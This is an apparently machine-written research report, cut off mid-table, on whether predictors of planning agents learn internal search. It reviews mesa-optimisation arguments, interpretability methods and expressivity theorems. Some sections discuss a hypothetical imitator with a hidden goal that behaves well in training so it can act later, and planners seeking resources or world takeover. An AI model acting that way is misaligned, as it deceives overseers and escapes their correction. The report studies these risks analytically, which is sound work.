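# Does Learning to Predict Other Agents Make a Model Plan?

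## What the question asks, and what would count as an answer

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) listed "human modeling" among the conditions that make a trained model more likely to carry out optimisation of its own. They argued that people often act as optimisers, so "reasoning about humans will likely involve reasoning about optimization", and a system that can do this can probably use the same machinery to do its own optimisation. They offered this conjecture in one short paragraph, without experimental evidence.

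Many machine-learning models learn from records of people's choices. One learns to predict a chess player's next move, another learns to predict which gamble a volunteer in a laboratory will take, and a language model learns to predict a writer's next word. Training adjusts the model to make its predictions more accurate, without explicitly teaching it to plan. But the people who made those choices did plan, at least some of the time, and the question is whether a model can predict their choices well without learning to do something similar.

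In this report, a *predictor* is a learned model trained to forecast what another agent will choose. A *planner* is an agent or program that chooses by comparing the expected results of possible courses of action. *Search* means generating several candidate actions or sequences of actions, evaluating them and selecting one. *Look-ahead* is a weaker requirement. A system looks ahead if it represents future moves or states and uses them to choose the present move, even if it considers only one line of play. An *amortised policy* is a direct mapping from situation to action that stores the results of earlier planning, usually done during training. A commuter who once compared four routes on a map and now drives the best one by habit is following an amortised policy. *Imitation learning*, a common way to build a predictor, trains a model to output the action that a recorded agent took in each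 situation.

### Three claims

If a predictor forecasts a planner very well, we could make three claims about it, each stronger than the last. The first is that its output matches a planner's. The second is that it produces that output by planning internally. The third is that this planning serves a goal of the predictor's own. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need quite different evidence.

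Whether a model plans internally depends on its mechanism, not on whether its behaviour matches that of an agent that plans. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally, among possible outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective that the system itself represents. Under this definition, what matters is the system's algorithm, not its input-output behaviour. For example, a bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because the search happened earlier, when a person designed it. They call a learned model that runs an optimisation process when in use a *mesa-optimiser*. A model that stores the right answer for each input separately can never be one, however good its answers are. They also concede that nobody has a general and precise definition of "optimiser", so reasonable people will disagree about some intermediate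 cases.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective a system appears to pursue, judging by its behaviour, from the objective its internal search actually uses. Predictors complicate this distinction. A model could run a complete search over a traveller's options, score them by the traveller's preferences, and report the winner as its forecast. It would be planning, and it would strictly meet the definition of a mesa-optimiser, but it would be using the traveller's preferences only to predict the traveller. The worry Hubinger and colleagues raised in 2019 also requires the model to run such a search for an end of its own.

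### A fork in the road

A traveller stands at a fork. The right-hand road ends at a prize of 2. The left-hand road leads to a second fork, where one branch ends at a prize of 3 and the other at a prize of 0. A planner works backwards from the second fork. It would take the 3 there, so it values the left-hand road at 3 and goes left, because 3 is more than 2.

Suppose three predictors have to forecast which road the planner will take. The first is a stored table that lists what earlier travellers did at each layout of roads, and it returns "left" for this one. The second uses a rule of thumb, that travellers take the road with more branches, and also returns "left". The third runs the two-step search just described and returns "left" as well. All three are right every time on this fork, so further testing on it cannot tell them apart.

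If the payoff of 3 is cut to 1, the left-hand road is worth at most 1, so the planner goes right. The table and the branch-counting rule still return "left". Only a predictor that responds to the later payoff changes its prediction to "right".

This test is useful, but a predictor can pass it without search. One that always points towards the largest number on the map gets both versions right. Putting the 3 back and adding a toll of 2 on the left-hand road would distinguish this predictor from a planner. The best net result on the left is then 1, so the planner goes right, while the largest-number rule still points left.

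| Forecaster | Left pays 3 or 0, right pays 2 | The 3 becomes 1 | The 3 is back, left has a toll of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner itself | left | right | right |
| Stored table of layouts | left | left | left |
| "More branches" rule | left | left | left |
| "Largest number" rule | left | right | left |
| Two-step search | left | right | right |

One could revise the largest-number rule to subtract tolls, then look for a new change that makes the revised rule fail. Each well-chosen change rules out particular alternatives to planning. An amortised policy is the hardest alternative to rule out, because a network trained on enough forks may map payoffs and tolls directly to the right direction without representing the two roads and comparing them.

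Pure storage, in which the predictor looks up answers in a table of recorded choices, is easier to dismiss. If situations differ in 20 independent yes-or-no features, there are 2 to the power of 20, or 1,048,576, possible situations. The table would need at least one recorded choice for each, and few collections of recorded choices would cover them all. Ten more features would multiply the number by 1,024. A predictor that does well on situations missing from its training data must be generalising, but this does not establish whether it does so by rules of thumb, an amortised policy or search.

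### Looking inside a network

If planning is a matter of mechanism, then answering the question requires examining the network's internal computation. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which performs arithmetic on the numbers it receives. The intermediate numbers are called *activations*, and one run from input to output, through a fixed number of layers, is a *forward pass*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the handful of tools researchers have for studying what happens during a forward pass.

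The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a given quantity from a network's activations. To probe a network that predicts travellers' choices, we would show it thousands of forks, record its activations at some layer, and train the probe to predict the best payoff down the left-hand road from those activations. If the probe succeeds on forks it wasn't trained on, the information about that payoff is present at that layer.

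Even this modest conclusion needs checks, because a sufficiently flexible probe can compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much accuracy it loses. Another is to try it on an untrained network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) used the second check. Its probe for a move two turns ahead reached 92% accuracy on the trained network and 15% on a randomly initialised copy. The probe alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

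A probe cannot show that the network uses the information the probe finds. That information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, complained that early work had largely assumed that the network does use it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this directly by removing sets of features from a model's activations. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the model's output far more than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

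To find out what a network uses, one has to interfere with it. *Activation patching* replaces part of the activations in one run with those from a run on another input. Take a network that forecasts "left" when the far prize is 3 and "right" when it is 1. Run it on the second fork, save the activations, then run it on the first fork and overwrite one part with the saved values. If the forecast swings to "right", that part was carrying information about the payoff on which the forecast depended. Barez and colleagues write the size of the effect as a difference:

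effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

Here M is some score of the output, such as how strongly the network favours "left" over "right".

The choice of the second input matters a great deal, because if the two forks differ in everything, almost any patch will change the answer and we learn nothing from the experiment. Jenner and colleagues looked for small changes to a chess position that altered a strong network's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network. Cutting the 3 to 1 is a change of this kind, since it would not affect the output of a branch-counting rule.

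*Ablation* is a blunter method that removes a part's contribution, for example by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and measures how the output changes. A part is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour degrades without it, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while the rest of the network runs on activations from a different input. Barez and colleagues report that researchers rarely find a small set of parts that is both necessary and sufficient, and that the sets they do find typically account for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

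Probes and interventions can disagree in both directions. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image network to count squares and rectangles, then applied probes and interventions at each of its 12 layers. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the image patches that held objects with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping those patches' activations did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the same patches, but swapping one object's activations from an image with two objects into an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. This shows that a failed probe does not prove the information is absent, though a single small network on an artificial task is weak evidence of how often such mismatches occur.

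Interventions can also mislead, for instance when components are redundant. If several components each carry enough information to settle the forecast, patching any one of them may flip it while ablating any one of them changes nothing. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives this possibility for an idealised model. In real networks, components with little influence can also take over once the main ones are removed, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds these backups by removing the main components first. So a component may matter to the network even if ablating it leaves the output unchanged.

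A second weakness is that an intervention can push the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce, and get the expected answer through a pathway the network never normally uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured this by building hidden pathways into four language models. Ordinary test sentences never activated these pathways, so they knew exactly which interventions had worked for the wrong reason. When they trained an intervention to produce the desired answer on a task about "he" and "she", between 81% and 100% of its successes came mostly through planted pathways that their detector could in principle identify. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of using an abnormal pathway. In an unmodified Qwen model, about 30% did for one restricted type of intervention on a grammar task. The detector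 is unreliable when every unit stays within its usual range, so the low figures don't rule out the problem. The risk seems greatest when researchers optimise the intervention itself until it works.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Behavioural tests can show whether a predictor matches a planner in the situations tested, and they can rule out specific shortcuts. Passing or failing such a test is weaker evidence about how the predictor works internally. A predictor that fails might still be planning, but with the wrong payoffs. It might also plan correctly and then not act on the result, a possibility that *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines in a chess network.

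A mathematical theorem, by contrast, can establish what every predictor of a certain kind must contain, or what a network of a certain size can compute, with no further experiment needed for the cases it covers. Whether a particular trained network meets the theorem's assumptions usually has to be tested empirically. Training a network on a planner whose method is known removes one uncertainty, but experimenters still have to find out what method the network uses.

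The best evidence that a model plans internally combines several methods. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets a reasonable standard: probing for the concepts a plan would need, studying how plans form in the activations, and then intervening to check that the plans drive behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that an effect should also hold on examples not used to find it.

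Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, say that a language model plans if it represents a later word early on and if suppressing that representation changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and removes the later word from the text. They have a separate category for cases they cannot decide, for instance because the later word was already in the prompt or because the intervention produced gibberish. This is a good, demanding test, but it detects look-ahead and does not require the model to weigh a second candidate. Jenner and colleagues note the same limit on their chess result, which concerns a single line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence of several lines in the same family of networks, which comes closer to search. To show search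 in full, researchers would have to find the candidates, their evaluations and the selection between them.

People can plan, so studies of how they predict one another can show that predicting by planning is possible and sometimes useful. But a neural network may solve the same problem in another way.

The hardest of the three claims to establish is that the predictor has a goal of its own, because two different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and only a maze with blue doors and other red objects would show which. The equivalent test for a predictor is a situation in which the accurate forecast differs from the answer that the supposed goal would favour. For example, a traveller's record might show that he always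 turns right, whatever lies to the left. If the prize of 3 is back on the left-hand road, the accurate forecast is still "right", but a predictor that had made the prize its own goal might answer "left". A predictor that had learned too little about this traveller might also answer "left", so the test is worth running only where the records are ample and the predictor has already shown that it can forecast him in other situations.

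## Arguments that predicting planners leads to planning

Hubinger and colleagues argued that people often optimise, that predicting them involves reasoning about optimisation, and that a system can reuse the machinery for that reasoning to optimise. They added that predicting a person might even require running something like human judgement, including motives for making one decision over another. Even when a task doesn't mention people, a model of them may help to predict the training data if people produced it.

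The claim that people optimise is the safest of these, although Hubinger qualified it. In an online exchange with his co-author Mikulik (*All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*), he said he would probably count people as optimisers, but not as central examples. Whether predicting people requires reasoning about optimisation depends on the person and the choice. If a commuter drives by habit, a predictor can easily forecast his behaviour from his record, and needs to consider his options only when something changes that the record doesn't cover.

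The claim about reusing the machinery is the weakest. Hubinger and his co-authors posted their argument online as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, and one reader tested it by replacing "optimisation" with other words. Being able to reason about photosynthesis does not enable a system to photosynthesise. A system that can reason about arithmetic may also be able to do sums, but the reader suspected that abstract reasoning about arithmetic uses different machinery from calculating.

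Planning seems closer to arithmetic than to photosynthesis, because it produces a decision, which is information. Reasoning about photosynthesis produces no sugar, but a predictor that runs through a traveller's options and picks the one he would like best has carried out a search. Not all reasoning about planning involves search, though. A historian can write that a general took the shorter road to save time without planning a route.

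### Having an optimiser and being one

Another reader of the post complained that "human modelling" conflates two things. A predictor might hold a model of human judgement and consult it like any other source of information, or it might itself become a human-like reasoner, with human-like goals, because this is a good way to approximate what people do. A further comment similarly distinguished a model that contains an optimiser from a model that is one. One of the post's authors replied that if the machinery is learned and entirely internal, the system can put it to any use.

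That reply shows only that a predictor that searches in order to forecast could, in principle, run the same search for a goal of its own. Having that ability doesn't give it a reason to do so, and its training rewards only the forecasts.

Hubinger gave a more general form of the argument in his exchange with Mikulik. If every efficient procedure for near-optimal behaviour has to perform some operation, then a trained model that behaves equally well must perform it too. The training algorithm cannot perform it for the model, because it adjusts the model only after the model has answered. The two were discussing whether a model has to learn while it runs. Hubinger's example was language modelling, where he thought a model must work out from the prompt what the writer is trying to do "and then do that".

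Mikulik accepted the logic, provided that one rules out a lookup table computed during training. The same logic applies to planning, but the conclusion depends on showing that any efficient predictor of planners must use search. An amortised policy is the obvious way to predict planners without it.

### Novelty and compression

Hubinger and colleagues also argued that some tasks favour search whether or not they involve people. A rule of thumb has to work in every situation a model will face, while a search only has to find a good action in the current one. They therefore expected search to be most useful when most situations are new.

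Their toy model makes this precise. It measures optimisation in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of options, so narrowing eight candidate policies to one takes three bits. The training process has P bits to spend, and the environment contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can tune the policy for each situation directly. It can also build a model that does x bits of optimisation itself whenever it runs, which costs f(x) bits. Training has to spread whatever remains, P − f(x), over all N situations, whereas the model applies its x bits in full to whichever situation it faces. The best choice of x gives each situation the most optimisation in total:

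x* = argmax [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ], subject to P − f(x) ≥ 0

For example, suppose P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x². Setting the derivative to zero gives x = N/20, until the budget runs out.

| Situations (N) | Run-time optimisation (x*) | Cost of building it | Tuning per situation | Total per situation | Total if x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 999.975 | 1,000.025 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 250 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
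| 200 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

With a single situation, almost all the optimization happens in advance, during training. With 100 situations, the model contributes 5 of the 12.5 bits itself. With 1,000, the derivative condition would give x = 50, but a model that powerful would require 25,000 bits, so the budget limits x to 10.

The result depends heavily on how one counts situations. A thousand forks with different numbers on the signs count as fewer than a thousand situations if "subtract the tolls and head for the largest number" works at most of them. If 20 such rules cover all the forks, N is 20, and x* falls from 10 to 1. A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* made the same point about GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which did well on many tasks with the same prediction policy. Hubinger and colleagues admitted that N is vague, since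 an environment can look uniform at one level of detail and random at another.

Some tasks are hard to do with rules that apply across many cases. One commenter on the online version described a game in which two players take turns adding "A" or "B" to a string. After each turn, a scrambling function called SHA-256 replaces the string with one that nobody can guess without computing it. The first player wins if the string, written in binary, begins with a 1 after ten turns. The ten turns can go 1,024 ways, and there is no known rule of thumb for telling which are good. If the game began from a random string each time, a table of past games would be useless too, and predicting a perfect player would seem to require working through the possibilities. A commenter who had argued that heuristics are always enough accepted this example and limited his claim to "realistic" tasks, which he said he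 did not yet know how to define. Predicting human choices is a realistic task in the ordinary sense, and those choices have many regularities.

How much training it takes to build a search is just as uncertain. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that the amount barely depends on the environment, because an optimisation algorithm is much the same in any environment. A reader objected that practical search relies on knowledge of the particular problem, which training also has to put into the model.

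Search may also need a lot of groundwork before it brings any benefit. Suppose that any search at all needs 250 bits of it, on top of the 10x². At N = 100, a model with search then gets the same 10 bits per situation as a model without it, and at smaller N it does worse. Even where search would be a net benefit, training might not find it. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, improves a network through many small changes. Hubinger and colleagues noted that performance may not improve until a large part of an optimisation algorithm is in place, so there may be no path of gradual improvements that leads to one.

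Their other general reason for expecting search is compression. Training tends to favour simpler models, and a method for finding a way through any maze can be much shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Training might therefore produce a model that can solve all mazes even if it has seen only one. By the same argument, a predictor may be able to describe a planner's choices much more briefly with his goal plus a search than with thousands of separate rules.

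### The cost of running a search

A short search program can take a long time to run. Hubinger and colleagues recognised that this weighs against their own argument. If training penalises slow models, it will tend to favour heuristics worked out in advance over optimisation at run time. In the toy model, a penalty of half a bit for every bit of run-time optimisation lowers x* from 5 to 2.5 at N = 100. They conjectured, speculatively, that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimiser. They also thought it made sense for training to do most of the optimisation for many models of the time, which took far more computation to train than to run.

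Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, pressed this much further. He argued that the compression argument borrows its idea of simplicity from human programmers, who value short programs because their own time is expensive. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, is probably one of the shortest sorting programs anyone could write, and it is hopeless to run. Gradient descent works under different constraints. It adjusts the parameters of a network that has a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory, looking for the best approximate answer within that budget. Any computation the network spends on comparing candidates is computation it cannot spend on a better direct policy. (What a fixed number of layers can and cannot compute is partly a mathematical question, which the next section takes up.)

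One reader defended the compression argument on other grounds, suggesting that simple behaviours take up more of the space of possible parameter settings, so training is more likely to find one. Vendrov replied that gradient descent seems to favour functions that are small in a mathematical sense rather than functions with a short description. He allowed that in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, search may need few resources compared with the alternatives, and a preference for simplicity could then lead training to favour search.

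Much of the later disagreement was about what counts as search. John Wentworth, whose version of the compression argument Vendrov had criticised, said that by "search" he meant any general method that takes in a problem and returns a plan to solve it. He pointed out that people who solve hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies and relatively little on comparing finished solutions. Vendrov agreed that people work this way, but said that evaluating a few dozen possibilities is not very search-like. *Searching for Search* (2022) said that "we don't even know what 'search' is".

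If comparing several candidate plans counts as search, a few dozen layers are enough for it. Vendrov's argument is strong against the claim that a network tries out thousands of plans in a single forward pass, but much weaker against the claim that it compares three or four. A predictor of ordinary human decisions may never need to compare more than that.

Vendrov was less sure about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. It combines a network that suggests moves with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that samples lines of play and concentrates on those that look best. The network closely resembles a predictor of planners because it learns to suggest the moves that the search chooses. Vendrov expected that the network does no searching of its own, but thought it might still fail in unfamiliar positions in ways similar to a search.

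### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that language models such as OpenAI's GPTs may need to be more intelligent than the people whose text they predict, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The person who wrote "3599, 59, 61" only had to multiply 59 by 61. To predict what follows "3599", a model has to factor it, which is far harder than multiplying when the numbers are long enough.

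Ordinary writing has similar asymmetries. People spend hours revising a passage, but the model has to predict each word in one forward pass. The model also has to anticipate which mistakes people will make unintentionally.

Training a model to predict planners keeps rewarding improvement even after the model plans as well as they do. If a novelist spent a month working out the ending of a detective story, a model that could infer the ending from the opening chapters would better predict the clues.

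But Yudkowsky's conclusion counts against the simplest version of the human-modelling argument. He would be surprised if GPT models ended up thinking as people do, because predicting human text is a different and harder task than being a person. Someone who predicts how a flint axe will chip, he wrote, does not do it mostly by behaving like a flint axe. A predictor could likewise forecast a plan without going through the planner's steps.

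Yudkowsky's argument is about what training rewards, and a network may fall well short of that. He said himself that GPT was not going to factor large numbers. A commenter who defended the post conceded that the lowest possible error on a task is a poor guide to what a particular system can reach. Another objected that the post shows only that GPT models are trained on a prediction task, which does not settle what kind of thing the trained models are. This second commenter added that by 2024 the question was losing practical importance, because developers were also training models on synthetic data and human feedback. Any planning found in a model with this further training may not come from prediction at all.

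### Is "optimal" a simpler hypothesis than "human"?

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, thought it especially likely that a model trained to imitate human decisions would become a mesa-optimiser. A flexible model with a bias towards simplicity should learn a good approximation of the process behind those decisions, which involves planning. But the approximation won't be exact, and Krueger worried that the model might learn to plan without learning the limits a person might have, such as planning only a certain distance ahead or wanting only a limited amount of something.

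Suppose a predictor learns from records of travellers who never look more than two forks ahead. If no map in the records has a large prize beyond the second fork, the rules "take the best prize within two forks" and "take the best prize anywhere" fit the records equally well. The second rule is shorter, but on a larger map it would predict that travellers head towards prizes they would never notice.

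Krueger was quite unsure how much this matters. The person may know things that the model doesn't, so the model's solution may look very different from human planning. The errors may be harmless. Developers could also restrict the kind of model they train to prevent solutions that resemble planning.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, responded to Krueger's argument and five others that a very capable imitator of people could cause human extinction. They restated his worry as that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would". Their main reply was that a predictor has to fit all of its data, and a model that predicts human behaviour in most contexts but optimal behaviour in a few special ones is more complex than one that predicts human behaviour throughout. They also argued that the dangerous kind of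 optimal planning would involve taking control of the world to ensure success, and that no person has ever behaved that way in any context. A system capable of such planning should therefore be able to distinguish it from human behaviour.

This is a good reply to the extreme version of the worry. A defender of Krueger can still argue for a milder version, in which the model looks five steps ahead where people look three. The data rules this out only if it includes enough cases where the fourth and fifth steps matter. Cohen and Hutter argued that if a small change to a model would make it fit the data better, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make that change. That is reasonable only where the data shows the error. A network might also learn to plan in general before it learns the limits of human planning, and someone might stop training it in between.

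Cohen and Hutter disputed what kind of planning an imitator would learn, which does not contradict the claim that the predictor plans internally. If the imitator learned to plan exactly as well as people do, with the same short horizons and laziness, they would be right about the danger, but it would still be planning internally.

### Whose goal would the plan serve?

In January 2023, Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that anything able to simulate a person doing means-end reasoning must be able to do such reasoning somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter took this as the start of an argument that a subroutine doing this reasoning would discover that it could best achieve its ends by gaining control over people. They repeated that human means-end reasoning is "a bit lazy", and that unlimited means-end reasoning has no obvious use in predicting people.

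They then made a more basic objection. A planning subroutine needs a goal, a list of available actions and an account of what those actions would do, and it returns a plan. Suppose a predictor simulates a person who wants to manufacture computers and can send emails and use a bank account. The subroutine works out which emails the person would send, but nobody sends them, so no computers are made. The plan is only a set of values in the memory of the machine running the predictor. To act in the world for itself, the subroutine would need to treat writing to that memory as its available action, and imitating a person doesn't require this.

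This reply is the strongest argument against inferring the third claim (that the planning serves a goal of the predictor's own) from the second. A predictor that searches the roads a traveller could take uses the traveller's goal and available actions, and nothing in the search gives it a goal of its own.

A defender can answer that people may supply the missing connection. If someone connects a language model's output to an email account, the system can act on a simulated person's plan. Cohen and Hutter considered a similar case when replying to a different argument, about a model that predicts a story in which a superintelligent machine takes over the world. They said that even if the model were connected to the internet, it would write what a human author would write, and human authors do not know how to take over the world. Good imitation does limit the output in this way, but the system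 could still carry out plans of ordinary human quality, for whatever goal the imitated person has.

Another argument for the third claim does not depend on simulating anyone. The argument, which Cohen and Hutter trace to Yudkowsky in 2008, is that a very good predictor has to decide what to pay attention to and what to think about in order to predict accurately. A planner with that goal might seek control of more resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter replied that such a planner would only need to model how its choices affect the computation that produces the forecast. A model in which those choices also affect the outside world would be much more complicated, and nothing in the planner's experience would support it. If they are right, a predictor could have its own goal but pursue it only within its own computation.

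Cohen and Hutter also considered an imitator with a hidden goal, which predicts people accurately during training so that it can act on that goal later. Such a network would need one part that computes what a person would do and another that determines whether to pass the answer on. During training the second part would always have to pass it on, which a constant could do just as well. They therefore expected training to replace that part with a constant or put its capacity to better use. They did not consider the argument conclusive, because it depends on the network's design and becomes more complicated when the same parameters do both jobs.

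That complication matters because Hubinger and his co-authors had shared machinery in mind in 2019. Cohen and Hutter compared this case to a network that learns to identify both the subjects of pictures and the artists on recordings, then gradually loses its ability to identify artists if its trainers stop giving it recordings. A defender can reply that a predictor of planners keeps using search, so only whatever stores the separate goal would fade. The analogy also assumes that the hidden goal already exists, and the human-modelling argument doesn't explain how training on forecasts would create it.

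Mikulik came to think the emphasis on search was a mistake. He was happy to drop the claim that trained agents are well described as optimisers and keep only the claim that their goals can differ from what training rewarded. On that view, a network could pursue its own goal through learned habits, so finding no search inside a predictor would not show that it has no goal.

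## What can be proved about predictors of planners

The arguments so far depend on judgements about what training is likely to find. Proofs can answer some narrower questions. The first is whether behaviour alone could establish that a predictor plans.

### Behaviour does not fix the mechanism

Perfect forecasts of a planner don't logically imply planning, as a well-known argument by the philosopher Ned Block shows. In 1981 he imagined a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation up to some fixed length. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would reply as sensibly as a person, but whoever compiled the conversations did all the thinking. Similarly, a table listing a planner's choice in every possible situation would perfectly predict the planner's choices without planning anything.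 Such a table is impractical, but the argument only requires that it be possible in principle.

Knowing everything an agent does is also not enough to infer what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models an agent as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planning rule, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The paper proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planning rule produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planning rule can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour.

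The traveller who turns left at the fork illustrates the problem. All four of these descriptions fit him:

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| The prizes at the ends of the roads | Searches both forks for the best prize |
| Nothing | Turns left regardless |
| To turn left, for its own sake | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid turning left | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

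Watching him at more forks does not rule out the odd descriptions, because we can extend them to each new fork by rewarding or penalising whatever he does there.

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring the simplest explanation does not settle the matter either. Adding a few symbols to any description of the traveller's behaviour turns it into one of the odd explanations, and no explanation that reproduces the behaviour can be much shorter than the shortest description of it. The odd explanations are therefore among the simplest. This part of their argument is only semi-formal, because they measure simplicity by the length of a computer program, and the result depends on choosing a reasonable programming language.

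This does not refute the compression argument for search, because the shortest description of the traveller's behaviour may itself be a program that searches for the best prize. In that case the rule "turns left regardless" would contain the search, and the only change would be in which parts are called "reward" and "planning rule". The ambiguity mainly affects claims that a system has a particular goal. It matters less for forecasting, because an observer who knows someone's complete behaviour can predict what he will do, whichever description is right.

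### Two models that agree until something changes

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how precisely an observer can predict an agent's choices in new conditions from its past behaviour. They assumed that the agent picks the action with the best expected outcome according to an internal model of causes and effects, and that in familiar conditions this model is exactly right about what each action does. These assumptions make the observer's job easier.

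In their example, an AI system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Patients belong to five equally common types, labelled A to E here, which nobody can observe directly. Blood pressure, recorded as 0 or 1, is 1 for types A and D. In familiar conditions, treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%, so the system prescribes treatment 1.

Now suppose every patient takes a second drug, which sets blood pressure to 1. The table shows who recovers under two models the system might have learned. The result for treatment 0 is before the slash, and the result for treatment 1 is after it.

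| Type | Usual blood pressure | Familiar conditions, both models | Pressure set to 1, model one | Pressure set to 1, model two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| B | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| C | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| D | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| E | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share recovering | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

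The two models give the same predictions for every possible observation before the second drug arrived. Afterwards, a system with model one would still prescribe treatment 1, while a system with model two would switch to treatment 0.

The same table gives the bounds. Types A and D already had a blood pressure of 1, so the records show how they respond: treatment 1 works for both and treatment 0 only for D. These two types give treatment 1 a lead of 20 percentage points, measured across all patients. The other three types make up 60% of patients, and no record shows how they respond at a blood pressure of 1. If treatment 0 worked for all of them and treatment 1 for none, treatment 1 would be 40 points behind overall. In the opposite case, it would be 80 points ahead. Bellot and colleagues express these limits as lower bounds: −0.4 for the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0, and −0.8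 for the advantage of treatment 0 over treatment 1. Since either treatment could be better, an observer can't rule out either choice.

They proved a general condition for when an observer can rule out a choice. In this example, treatment 1's known lead would have to exceed the share of patients whose response is unknown, but the lead is 20 points and the share is 60%. The limits loosen to −0.55 and −0.88 if the system's model may be slightly wrong about familiar conditions, and they tighten if observers have also seen the system at work in other environments. If the system knows that something about blood pressure will change but not what, past behaviour cannot rule out any choice.

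These limits apply to every predictor, including one that plans. A predictor that works through the medical system's decision internally has to use one of the two models, and the records don't show which. The forks avoid this difficulty because the traveller and the predictor can both see the payoffs and tolls on the map.

### What one forward pass can compute

Even with the right model, a predictor may be unable to complete the calculation. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves a limit of this kind for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. If the precision of a transformer's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, then circuits of a fixed depth can do anything that one forward pass can do. These circuits consist of simple gates, each of which checks whether enough of its inputs are 1. A longer input may use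 more gates side by side, but not a longer chain of them. The class of problems that such circuits can solve is called TC⁰.

Reasoning that needs more consecutive steps as a problem grows doesn't seem to fit into this class. For example, a traveller with a map of one-way roads might turn left whenever some route from the left-hand road reaches his destination, and otherwise turn right. To forecast him correctly on every map, a predictor must work out whether such a route exists. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists this among the problems that a transformer cannot solve at every size in a single pass. That conclusion assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than a class of problems called NL. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no fixed transformer can exactly forecast, in one pass, a planner who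 searches as deeply as each map requires. The 2022 paper also lists AI planning among the problems out of reach. In its most general form, planning is so hard that this conclusion needs no unproven assumption.

A planner who looks far ahead can still be easy to predict. If the map lists the net prize for every complete route, a network can compare all the prizes at once, however long the routes are. The difficulty arises when each step of the calculation depends on the result of the previous one.

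The theorem also doesn't favour habits over search. If no forward pass can compute the right answer on every map, then no amortised policy that runs in one pass can either. Vendrov's argument against inner search, that a network has a fixed number of steps, therefore applies to habits too.

*Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) later extended the result to levels of precision far beyond what is practical. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers inside TC⁰ if they answer without writing out intermediate steps.

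But there are several ways around the limit. It applies only to sufficiently large inputs, and a network may easily solve the same problem on small ones. A chessboard always has 64 squares, so these theorems alone don't rule out a network that forecasts a chess engine perfectly, though it might have to be enormous. A network can also memorise the answers for common maps, or approximate the planner. A predictor that is right on 95% of maps doesn't contradict a theorem about being right on all of them, although for some problems even a good approximation is provably hard.

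The remaining way around is to write out intermediate steps before answering, which language-model researchers call a *chain of thought*. Each written step becomes input for the next forward pass, so the calculation can continue for as long as the writing does. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps for an input of length n:

| Steps written before the answer | What transformers can solve |
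|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most, problems that a computer can solve with a very small (logarithmic) memory |
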